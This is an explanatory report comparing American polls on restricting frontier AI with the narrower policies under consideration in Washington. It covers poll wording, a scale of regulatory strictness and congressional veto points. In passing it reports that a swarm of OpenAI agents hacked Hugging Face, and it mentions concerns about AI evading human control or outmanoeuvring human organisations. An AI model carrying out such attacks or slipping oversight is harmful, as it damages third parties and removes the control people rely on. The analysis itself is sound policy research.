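# Public Support for Restricting Advanced AI and the Narrower Range of Policies Considered in Washington

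## What the gap is and how it can be measured

In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults told pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Earlier that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

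Both remarks concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which are made by a handful of large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who want limits on these systems cite cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs and the chance that humans lose control of them. People who resist limits cite harm to innovation and the rivalry with China. A person could agree with both remarks, because the pollsters asked about pace, while Johnson was rejecting one remedy, the most drastic available. Measuring the gap between the public and Washington therefore requires comparing poll answers about a given kind of rule with Washington's action on the same kind of rule.

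### The scale of restriction

A capability restriction limits how powerful an AI system a company may build or release, for example by banning the training of any model with more than a set amount of computing power. A law against using AI to screen job applicants governs a use, and a duty to publish test results governs what the maker discloses, so neither is a capability restriction. All of these are called "AI regulation", so we can learn little about which kind people want from their support for regulation in general. Rules can be sorted into five levels by how much freedom they take from a developer.

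| Step | What the law demands of the developer | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No rules | Nothing specific to AI | A company lets the government test its model because it wishes to |
| 1. Disclosure | To publish or report information | A company must post its safety plan on its website |
| 2. Mandatory testing or audit | To let someone check the model or the company | An outside auditor must examine each new model, whatever the result |
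| 3. Licensing or power to block | To get permission, or to obey an order to withhold a model | A company may not release a model until an agency approves it |
| 4. Pause or prohibition | To stop | Nobody may train a model stronger than today's for two years |

Only the last two steps restrict capability. At step 2, a developer can still release a model that does badly, with some damage to the developer's reputation. Car regulation falls somewhere between steps 2 and 3, because federal safety officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. AI companies submit to federal testing voluntarily, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), so that testing is at step 0, however thorough it is.

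The order of the steps is more certain than the distances between them. A licence that only five companies need restricts less than one that every university laboratory needs, and a six-month pause restricts less than a permanent ban. Preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject, makes a policy even harder to place among the steps. A federal disclosure law that also cancelled one state's licensing law would tighten the rules in most of the country and loosen them in that state.

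The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous. Researchers use it for a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and a prohibition at step 4 might cover only such systems. But on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). An official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that legal definitions did not change.

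One can define the gap as the distance between the highest step on the scale that a majority supports and the highest step that Washington has reached. "Reached" could refer to at least three things, namely what is law, what Congress is seriously considering, or what its leaders say they would accept. The choice matters a good deal because any member can introduce a bill at any step, so counting introduced bills will make the gap look small, while counting enacted laws will make it look large.

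### Opinion, salience and two measures of representation

In polling, opinion is whether a person is for or against something, and intensity is how strongly they hold that view. Issue salience is how important the issue is to them, especially when they decide how to vote. People can easily feel strongly about an issue that has low salience for them. For example, many people have strong views on daylight saving time but have never based a vote on it.

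The salience of an issue can change an election result even when opinion on the issue stays the same. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 800 support a licensing rule for frontier models and 200 oppose it. The incumbent opposes the rule and is on course to win by 520 votes to 480. If 2 percent of voters decide their vote on the issue, 16 in favour of the rule and 4 against, the incumbent still wins by 508 to 492, even if all 16 had planned to back the incumbent and all 4 the challenger. If 20 percent decide on the issue, with the same proportions and prior voting plans, the incumbent loses 160 votes, gains 40 and is defeated by 600 to 400.

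These are the largest possible swings, because many supporters of the rule would have favoured the challenger anyway. One side may also care more than the other. If 15 of the original 20 single-issue voters opposed the rule, a politician would gain votes by going against the 80 percent who support it.

Political scientists have two measures of how well policy fits opinion. Congruence is whether policy matches what the majority wants at a given time. Responsiveness is whether policy becomes more likely to change as public support for the change rises. In symbols, let Y be what a legislator does and Y\* what the constituents want. Congruence is then a function of the difference Y − Y\* that peaks when the two are equal, for instance −|Y − Y\*|. Responsiveness is the coefficient β in the regression

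Y = α + βY\* + e,

fitted across many legislators or policies, where α is a constant and e is the error.

A government can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose voters in four districts want steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the scale, and their representatives back steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we treat the steps as evenly spaced, β is 1 and α is −1. The representatives' positions match the differences between districts exactly, but each representative is one step short of what their voters want.

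Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, found a milder version of this pattern. They estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies, from abortion to law enforcement, and compared it with state law. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, yet it agreed with the majority only half the time. Matsusaka (2025) cites several later studies that also found policy matching majority opinion about half the time. A mismatch on AI would therefore not be unusual, and its existence alone would not show that something peculiar to AI caused it.

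The federal government makes one AI policy for the whole country, so an observer can check congruence on any given day. Estimating responsiveness takes many policies or many years, and AI is too recent an issue for either. Expectations about whether Washington will follow the public on AI must therefore be based on its record with other issues.

### How a federal rule comes about

The most durable federal rule is a statute, a law that Congress passes. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. In June 2026, for example, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the government's AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a committee approves may still not get a vote by the full chamber. In the House, the majority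 party's leaders control which bills reach the floor, and a simple majority can pass them.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority needs votes from the other side. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, on this problem when he discussed a possible committee vote on AI in September 2026: "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Congressional leaders can shorten this process by attaching a measure to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence bill, but they decide which measures to attach.

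A veto point is a stage at which one actor can stop a bill. Examples are the committee chair, the Senate filibuster (extended debate that takes 60 votes to end) and the presidential veto. A bill with decent prospects at every stage can still be unlikely to pass, because it must clear all of them. If a bill had to clear five stages and had an independent 70 percent chance at each, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. This calculation simplifies the process, because real stages are not independent. A president's known hostility to a bill, for example, discourages congressional leaders from spending time on it at all.

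A president can also instruct federal agencies through an executive order without a vote in Congress. The next president can revoke the order, however, and it cannot create a licensing system for private companies without a statute authorizing it. A president can still use an order to make requests of companies. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. This request is step 0 on the scale, whereas a statute requiring the same 30-day provision would be step 2.

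The body that does most of the civilian testing began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its duties as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and evaluating capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those useful for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. None of these duties includes the power to stop a release.

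ABC News reported that the Center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that as of November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Control over the Center has also been shifting towards the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, three senior officials were to report to the head of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Trump has separately set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

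### Possible explanations and the evidence for them

For policy to follow opinion, voters must have settled preferences and act on them, and lawmakers must know those preferences and be both willing and able to respond. The gap could open at any of these points, which gives seven candidate explanations:

- Soft opinion. People agree with a pollster's proposal without having thought about it, and would change their minds on hearing its costs.
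- Low salience. They mean what they say, but vote on prices, health care or party loyalty.
- Misreading. Lawmakers have the wrong idea of what their voters want. There is precedent: *Chapter 3 Theory*, an online study of representation, cites work by Broockman and Skovron (2017), who found that state legislators systematically misjudge opinion in their districts.
- Sincere disagreement. Lawmakers know what voters want and think it unwise. Johnson's argument about China is of this type.
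- Industry influence. Companies sway lawmakers through lobbying, campaign money and technical expertise that congressional offices lack.
- Veto points. Enough lawmakers agree with the public, and a few well-placed people stop the bill.
- Lack of a workable design. Nobody has settled which models a restriction would cover, how officials would detect violations, or who would enforce it. An agency with $10 million a year could hardly run a licensing system.

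Several of these explanations could be true together, but they lead to different forecasts. If the gap exists mainly because voters care little about AI, it should narrow as they come to care more. If support for limits is weakly held, greater attention might shrink it, because opponents would begin to campaign against the limits. If veto points are the obstacle, voters have to care enough to change who holds those positions or what the people in them fear.

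No single kind of evidence can separate all seven. A poll measures how many people choose an answer to one wording on one date. Polls are more trustworthy when they use a probability panel, which researchers recruit by random selection, than an opt-in panel of web volunteers, but even a perfect sample cannot show what people would think after a year of advertising. Survey experiments get closer by giving randomly chosen groups different wordings or arguments, which lets researchers isolate the effect of each, though respondents typically meet the argument only once and on its own. Questions about salience, like other questions about motive, are less reliable because people are poor judges of why they vote as they do.

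The legislative record shows exactly what lawmakers introduced and passed, but little else about their positions. When a bill never reaches a vote, we can't tell from the record whether most members opposed it or one chair disliked it. Surveys and interviews with lawmakers help, but a politician who fears a donor has good reason to cite competition with China instead of admitting it. Lobbying reports and campaign filings show who spent how much, but not what would have happened without the money. Companies tend to fund politicians who already agree with them, so a match between donations and votes is consistent with both industry influence and sincere disagreement with the public.

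Comparison can avoid some of these problems. Most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's general 60-vote rule (Nebraska's, where ending a filibuster takes 33 of 49 members, is an exception). If states pass restrictions that Congress does not, veto points become a more plausible explanation, though states also differ from Congress in their voters, budgets and concern with foreign rivals. Statistical studies of many policies show an average tendency, which AI may not follow. We can trace past campaigns to limit other technologies and products from first alarm to final law, but there are few of them and we choose them knowing how they ended. Counting likely votes in the next Congress can rule out some outcomes, but it can't be used to predict which of the others would follow from a sudden accident or a change of heart by the president.

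## What national polls find

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Labow reports that 64 percent of adults chose "too quickly", including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. NORC uses a probability panel and interviews some of its members by telephone, so it also reaches people who are rarely online. The margin of sampling error is plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

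AP-NORC asked what the government's priorities should be, which is closer to a policy question than asking about AI's pace, because an opinion about pace can't be placed on the scale of restriction. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, and on promoting technological innovation. Rules that keep AI under control would probably slow some innovation, though.

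### Why readings of "too fast" vary

In other 2026 polls, between half and 71 percent of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults held this view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in a poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May. In September, half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast in a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a critic of the AI industry who had lost a race for Congress in New York. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, adds that the same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

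Chance cannot explain a spread of 21 points. Two polls that each have a margin of error of 3 points will rarely differ by more than about 4 points (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2) if they measure the same thing in the same population.

The answer choices explain part of the difference between the Pew and AP-NORC polls. Pew let people say "not sure", and 16 percent did, while 97 percent of AP-NORC's sample chose one of its three answers. The headline figures are nearly identical, at 63 percent for Pew and 64 percent for AP-NORC, but among people who gave an opinion they are 75 percent (63 out of 84) and 66 percent (64 out of 97), a nine-point gap. One plausible reason is that people without a view tend to choose the middle answer when they can't easily say they're unsure.

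Question wording and recruitment also affect the results. Three weeks after its 71 percent reading, YouGov put a similar question to a new sample, and 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents chose "too quickly", which implies a total in the mid-sixties. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, whose members may follow technology news more closely than most people. The Bores poll sampled registered voters, while the others sampled all adults. This probably explains little of its low figure, since YouGov found majorities for "too quickly" in every party and age group.

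Events seem to have had surprisingly little effect on public opinion. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but AP-NORC's result after the attack is within a point of Pew's result before it. In a longer series from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52 percent in both the summer of 2023 and June 2026. It had been 38 percent in December 2022, so most of the change came in the first months after the release of ChatGPT.

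Party may be the exception. Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" in YouGov's second poll, but 22 points more likely in AP-NORC's. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, though a difference between two pollsters is weak evidence of a change over time.

In March, 51 percent of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Some of them may welcome that pace, so the result doesn't show that 51 percent think AI is developing too fast.

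Comparisons usually start with an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that said at its founding that it would advocate a cautious approach. In that poll, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Other surveys that year found much less alarm. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent thought the pace too fast, 30 percent thought it fine and 19 percent were uncertain. In a survey by the polling firm Public First, listed by the research group AI Impacts, 33 percent wanted to slow down and 39 percent wanted to continue at around the same pace. The AI Policy Institute's figures leave only 20 percent for all other answers, so its respondents probably had no comparable middle option. The difference between its 72 percent and AP-NORC's 64 is therefore not good evidence that concern has fallen since 2023.

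### Support for more regulation

Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation when pollsters ask about it without describing it. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The poll also found that 57 percent of voters thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54 percent thought the same of Congress. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, adds that a third of Republicans held this view of the administration.

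Other pollsters got similar results with slightly different questions. In a CNN/SSRS poll of 1,206 adults on 16–17 September, 71 percent said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. That view was held by 85 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans, according to a Korean report on the poll, *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (김, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74 percent of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025. Quinnipiac's live interviewers reached 1,397 adults by calling random telephone numbers from 19 to 23 March. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two thirds of Americans gave an equivalent answer.

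These answers could belong at any step above 0. In March, Quinnipiac asked a more specific question about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. 45 percent of respondents wanted the federal government to require disclosure, 38 percent wanted a complete ban and 11 percent wanted no regulation. More than eight in ten therefore favoured government action, but fewer than half of those people wanted a complete ban.

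Proposals for a new agency are only slightly more specific. In a Harris survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, published around 1 October, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). A July survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of AI developers (Baeza Garcia, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, 2026). Such an agency could operate at step 1, 2 or 3, depending on its powers.

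Quinnipiac University Poll's second AI survey of the year, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found the clearest majority for a concrete rule. Of 1,202 adults surveyed on 24–27 September, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. The question mentioned a drawback, which makes the result more impressive, but it did not state the penalty for failing. The rule would be near step 2 if a company could release a model that failed the standard and pay a fine, and step 3 if the company had to withhold the model.

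### Support for stopping, and for a ban on superintelligence

The same Quinnipiac poll offered four positions on what AI companies should do. Thirty percent of adults chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) accurately reports that nearly eight in ten Americans want to slow or stop AI, but only a minority of that group wants to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concludes from the network's own September poll that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

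Few pollsters ask about superintelligence itself. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette did so for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose 2023 letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and from a panel. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the descriptions respondents read. "Expert-level AI" would perform as well as skilled professionals across many tasks. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work, and could improve itself and outmanoeuvre human organisations. Respondents also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

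Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64 percent of respondents did not want anyone to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. That figure combines the 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it with the roughly 34 percent who would accept it after proof of safety. For expert-level AI, 17 percent said never and 40 percent wanted proof first. Only 5 percent wanted developers to build either kind as quickly as possible.

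In a separate set of questions, people said whether they supported each of several approaches to advanced AI. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. These figures add up to 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of the sample supported both. A person can consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But more people supported regulating AI "like software" than supported the pause, even though software makers generally need no permission to release a product. Support for the pause in this survey is therefore better read as willingness to accept one than as a first choice.

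Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined the term as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Later polls will also need to define it, because the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Some of the 58 percent might not support a law against companies building superintelligent AI, either because they would prefer a government project or because they distrust the government to enforce a ban.

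The table ranks the main results by how strict each proposal is. The ranking is approximate because pollsters rarely say who would enforce a rule or what would happen to a company that broke it.

| Proposal | Support | Sample | Nearest step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter government regulation | 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans | Registered voters, October 2026 | Any of 1 to 4 | International Business Times |
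| A bipartisan agency to regulate AI | 74% | Voters, about October 2026 | 1, 2 or 3 | MediaPost |
| Independent safety standards, even at the price of slower development | 86% | Adults, September 2026 | 2 or 3 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Extensive testing before deployment, as for pharmaceuticals | About 73% | Adults, autumn 2025 | 3 | Future of Life Institute |
| Immediate pause until proven safe, asked on its own | 64% | Adults, autumn 2025 | 4 | Future of Life Institute |
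| Stop powerful AI until evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | Adults, September 2026 | 4 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Never develop superhuman AI | 30% | Adults, autumn 2025 | 4 | Bryson Gillette |

### Sponsors and wording

Support for regulation in general is about as high in neutral polls as in those from advocacy groups, which have an interest in large numbers. The Future of Life Institute found 73 percent in favor of heavy regulation, while 74 percent in Quinnipiac's poll and 71 percent in CNN's said the government does too little. On the pace of AI development, the lowest reading of 2026 came from the poll for Bores, who presumably wanted a higher one.

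Support shrinks much more when respondents can choose a milder option. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59 percent favored strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. That is still more than two to one, but well below 73 percent. Support for halting development fell more steeply, from 64 percent when respondents were asked only about a pause to 30 percent when they could also choose slowing down. This comparison is imperfect because the two polls were a year apart and worded differently.

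Most of these polls therefore show majority support for regulating AI but not for prohibiting it. The closest to an exception is the finding that 58 percent oppose companies building superintelligence. Both superintelligence polls come from one firm, so they can't serve as independent checks on each other. CNN's finding that 88 percent of adults are more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence also suggests support for prohibition, but people can worry about something without wanting to ban it.

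Summaries of the polls often don't distinguish support for regulation from support for prohibition. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) told lawmakers that voters in both parties "support aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". Around 70 percent support aggressive regulation and, in the polls that offered alternatives, around 30 percent support prohibition.

### Whom people trust to regulate

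Most Americans do not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. In another survey, Gallup found that only 16 percent thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules, but 53 percent favoured companies working together on a shared set. Nearly the same share, 54 percent, wanted the federal government to write the rules (people could choose both). A voluntary industry agreement may be more popular than the distrust of AI executives suggests.

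Politicians also get poor ratings on AI. AP-NORC found that 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of it. Asked which party would do a better job on the issue, 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent said the Republicans and 39 percent said that neither could be trusted. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a lead on AI of 42 to 29 percent among registered voters, with 13 percent volunteering that there was no difference. The results most likely differ because Quinnipiac did not offer "neither" as an answer. This evidence suggests that the Democratic lead on AI is real but shallow, and that many who prefer Democrats on the issue would say they trust neither party if given that option.

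Respondents tend to prefer that scientists and independent experts oversee AI. Gallup found that 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, which would be step 2 if required by law. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, adults most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed closely by national regulatory agencies. Technology companies ranked fourth overall but first among the 15 percent of respondents who knew least about what AI can do. Navigator Research also found that people trusted independent experts most to regulate AI.

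This preference is hard to satisfy through Congress. Scientists can test models and advise, but under American law only a government body can order a company to withhold a product, and politicians appoint the people who run that body. The word "bipartisan" in the Harris question may have reassured respondents about political control, and support for an agency under the current president's control could well be lower.

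### Limits of these polls

The published margins of error cover only random sampling error. In its December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, Fox News warned that question wording and order can also affect results. The 34-point difference between the two questions about stopping AI is far larger than any margin of error in this section.

National polls also provide almost no information about individual districts. AP-NORC's sample, one of the largest here, averages about five people for each of the 435 House seats. A member of Congress who doubts that local voters agree with the national results can't use these surveys to check.

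Many respondents had thought little about the subject before the interview. Only 24 percent of adults in the 2025 superintelligence survey scored high on a test of what AI systems can already do. Among the lowest scorers, 39 percent supported unrestricted development, although that group's two most popular approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Some of these people were probably agreeing with whatever the interviewer proposed. Better-informed respondents were more worried. Seventy-nine percent of high scorers called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. This suggests that knowing more about AI does not simply make people less worried, though people who already worry about AI may be the ones who read about it.

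Polls of this kind also cannot show what people would give up. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation and 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China was important. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank these two priorities. Pollsters can find out only by making people choose. The AI Policy Institute tried to do this in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), presenting most policies alongside the strongest objection to them.

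## Whether support survives trade-offs, wording and party cues

People will answer poll questions about things they have never considered. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse showed that some of these answers may mean little. He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but they differed by about the same amount. Converse concluded that a minority held real opinions on such issues and that most of the rest answered more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes.

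John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives a more charitable account of respondents. Zaller argues that most people hold several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Someone who has just read about a cyberattack may favour limits on AI, then oppose them a week later after hearing that AI spotted a relative's tumour. These answers aren't random, but wording, recent news and politicians' remarks can shift them.

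People with a firm preference should give the same answer months later, and to a differently worded question that means the same thing. They should also keep that preference after hearing about the policy's costs or learning that leaders of their own party oppose it. Steady national totals are weak evidence of firmness, because people who switch in opposite directions can cancel each other out. For example, Pew Research Center's national figure for concern about AI barely moved between 2023 and June 2025. But Pew's breakdown by party, which the blog prorevnews (2026) reposted, shows that concern fell by 9 points among Republicans over that period and grew among Democrats.

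### Four answers from one survey

The AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 shows how much support for a capability restriction depends on the alternative. The exact questions are in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Voters compared three policies, two at a time:

- No regulation. Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the makers of models would face no new rules.
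- Guardrails. Companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- A ban. Building anything more powerful than existing systems would be illegal until research proved that such systems would be safe.

Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to the ban by 66 to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. In a separate question, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

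Support for a prohibition is 21, 63 or 82 percent, depending on the figure quoted. The first two are easy to reconcile. If we leave out people who were unsure and assume that nobody ranks the middle option (guardrails) last, the three contests imply roughly the following division of voters.

| Ranking, best to worst | Voters per 100 | Guardrails or no regulation? | Guardrails or ban? | Ban or no regulation? |
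|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, ban, no regulation | 55 | Guardrails | Guardrails | Ban |
| Ban, guardrails, no regulation | 24 | Guardrails | Ban | Ban |
| Guardrails, no regulation, ban | 12 | Guardrails | Guardrails | No regulation |
| No regulation, guardrails, ban | 9 | No regulation | Guardrails | No regulation |

About a quarter of these voters prefer the ban to the other options, close to the 30 percent of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll who chose to stop AI development when slowing it was also an option. The largest group would accept a ban only if the alternative were no regulation. The institute interprets its result more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as a call for a ban.

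That rejection could still matter in Congress, where members often vote on one bill against the status quo, with no moderate alternative. However, the institute's "no regulation" option sounds worse than the status quo. Under existing law, people harmed by a product can often sue its maker, whereas the survey placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. A ban would probably have beaten a neutral description of current law by a smaller margin than 63 to 17.

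The 82 percent figure is the weakest evidence about policy. "Should not build" could describe a moral duty, a licence condition or a criminal law. The statement covers only AI smarter than humans, while the ban covered anything stronger than today's models. A voter could consistently agree with the statement and prefer guardrails to a ban, because the guardrails also had to prevent AI from evading human control. If officials enforced that requirement by withholding models that failed, it would be a step 3 rule. The survey did not specify a penalty, so the 66–21 result shows that voters reject a blanket ban, but not that they reject limits on capability.

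Agree/disagree statements are also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever they read. All three of the institute's agree/disagree statements favoured control of AI, and they drew between 82 and 86 percent agreement. A reversed statement, such as "companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans", would have shown how many people agree with everything. The bias is unlikely to have created the majority, though, because genuine agreement would fall below half only if more than 32 of the 82 percentage points came from people who agree out of habit.

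The institute advocates caution about AI, and its report describes the survey as a harder test than it was. The report says the central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument. But in the published wording, none of the three questions comparing guardrails, a ban and no regulation mentions an objection to guardrails, such as slower progress, lost jobs or competition from China. The institute notes that YouGov repeated some of the questions in 2023 and got similar results, but that only checks the panel of respondents and doesn't show whether the wording was fair.

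It is also unclear whether the institute assigned different wordings at random. The report mentions split-sample experiments, in which random halves of a sample see different versions of a question. But the toplines give a separate sample size only for questions that depended on an earlier answer, which suggests that everyone answered all the policy questions. If so, choosing guardrails over no regulation may have influenced people's answers to the questions that followed. The report's range of 59 to 78 percent support for federal oversight doesn't isolate the effect of wording either, because the questions also describe different policies.

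Two other questions in the survey, about a ban on new data centres in the respondent's community, are easier to interpret. As with the ban on stronger models, the institute varied the alternative. Respondents preferred the ban by 57% to 21% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but opposed it by 47% to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had guardrails. Support was 19 points lower with guardrails as the alternative, compared with a 42-point drop for the ban on stronger models. Opposition to data centres seems firmer than opposition to stronger models, perhaps because guardrails on AI systems would not reduce noise or electricity bills.

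The institute also asked about preemption. Only 16 percent of voters, and just 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20 percent of voters would let states set their own rules, and 50 percent would let states regulate until Congress passes a law. The report adds the last two groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. One could just as easily add the 16 percent and the 50 percent, and conclude that 66 percent would accept federal control once Congress has acted. The question included no details of the federal law, so we can't tell whether the 50 percent would give up state rules for a weak disclosure law.

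### Counterarguments, slower progress and China

The institute did present both sides in other questions. One described a bill that would require companies to test the most powerful systems before release, along with the objection that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Voters supported the bill by 71 percent to 13. They also favoured a formal safety review of advanced models by 65 percent to 19, after reading that it could create red tape.

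The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about similar policies in February 2026 without giving any arguments. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an opt-in survey of 2,509 adults, 78 percent favoured requiring new AI programs to pass a government-designed test and 22 percent opposed it. The question covered programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The institute let voters answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, but 85 percent of the rest supported mandatory testing. The objections therefore seem to have reduced support for testing only a little, though the two surveys asked about different systems.

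Support for international rules looks much softer:

- In the Maryland survey, 77 percent favoured working towards a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, with no arguments given.
- In the institute's survey, 55 percent supported shared international safety standards and 26 percent opposed them. Voters had read that such agreements might give foreign governments influence over American companies while China continued without restrictions.
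- Fox News made people choose in May 2026. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently.

The gap between the parties also widened, from 4 points in the Maryland survey and 6 in the institute's to about 20 in the Fox News poll. In that poll, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Differences between the proposals explain part of the decline in support.

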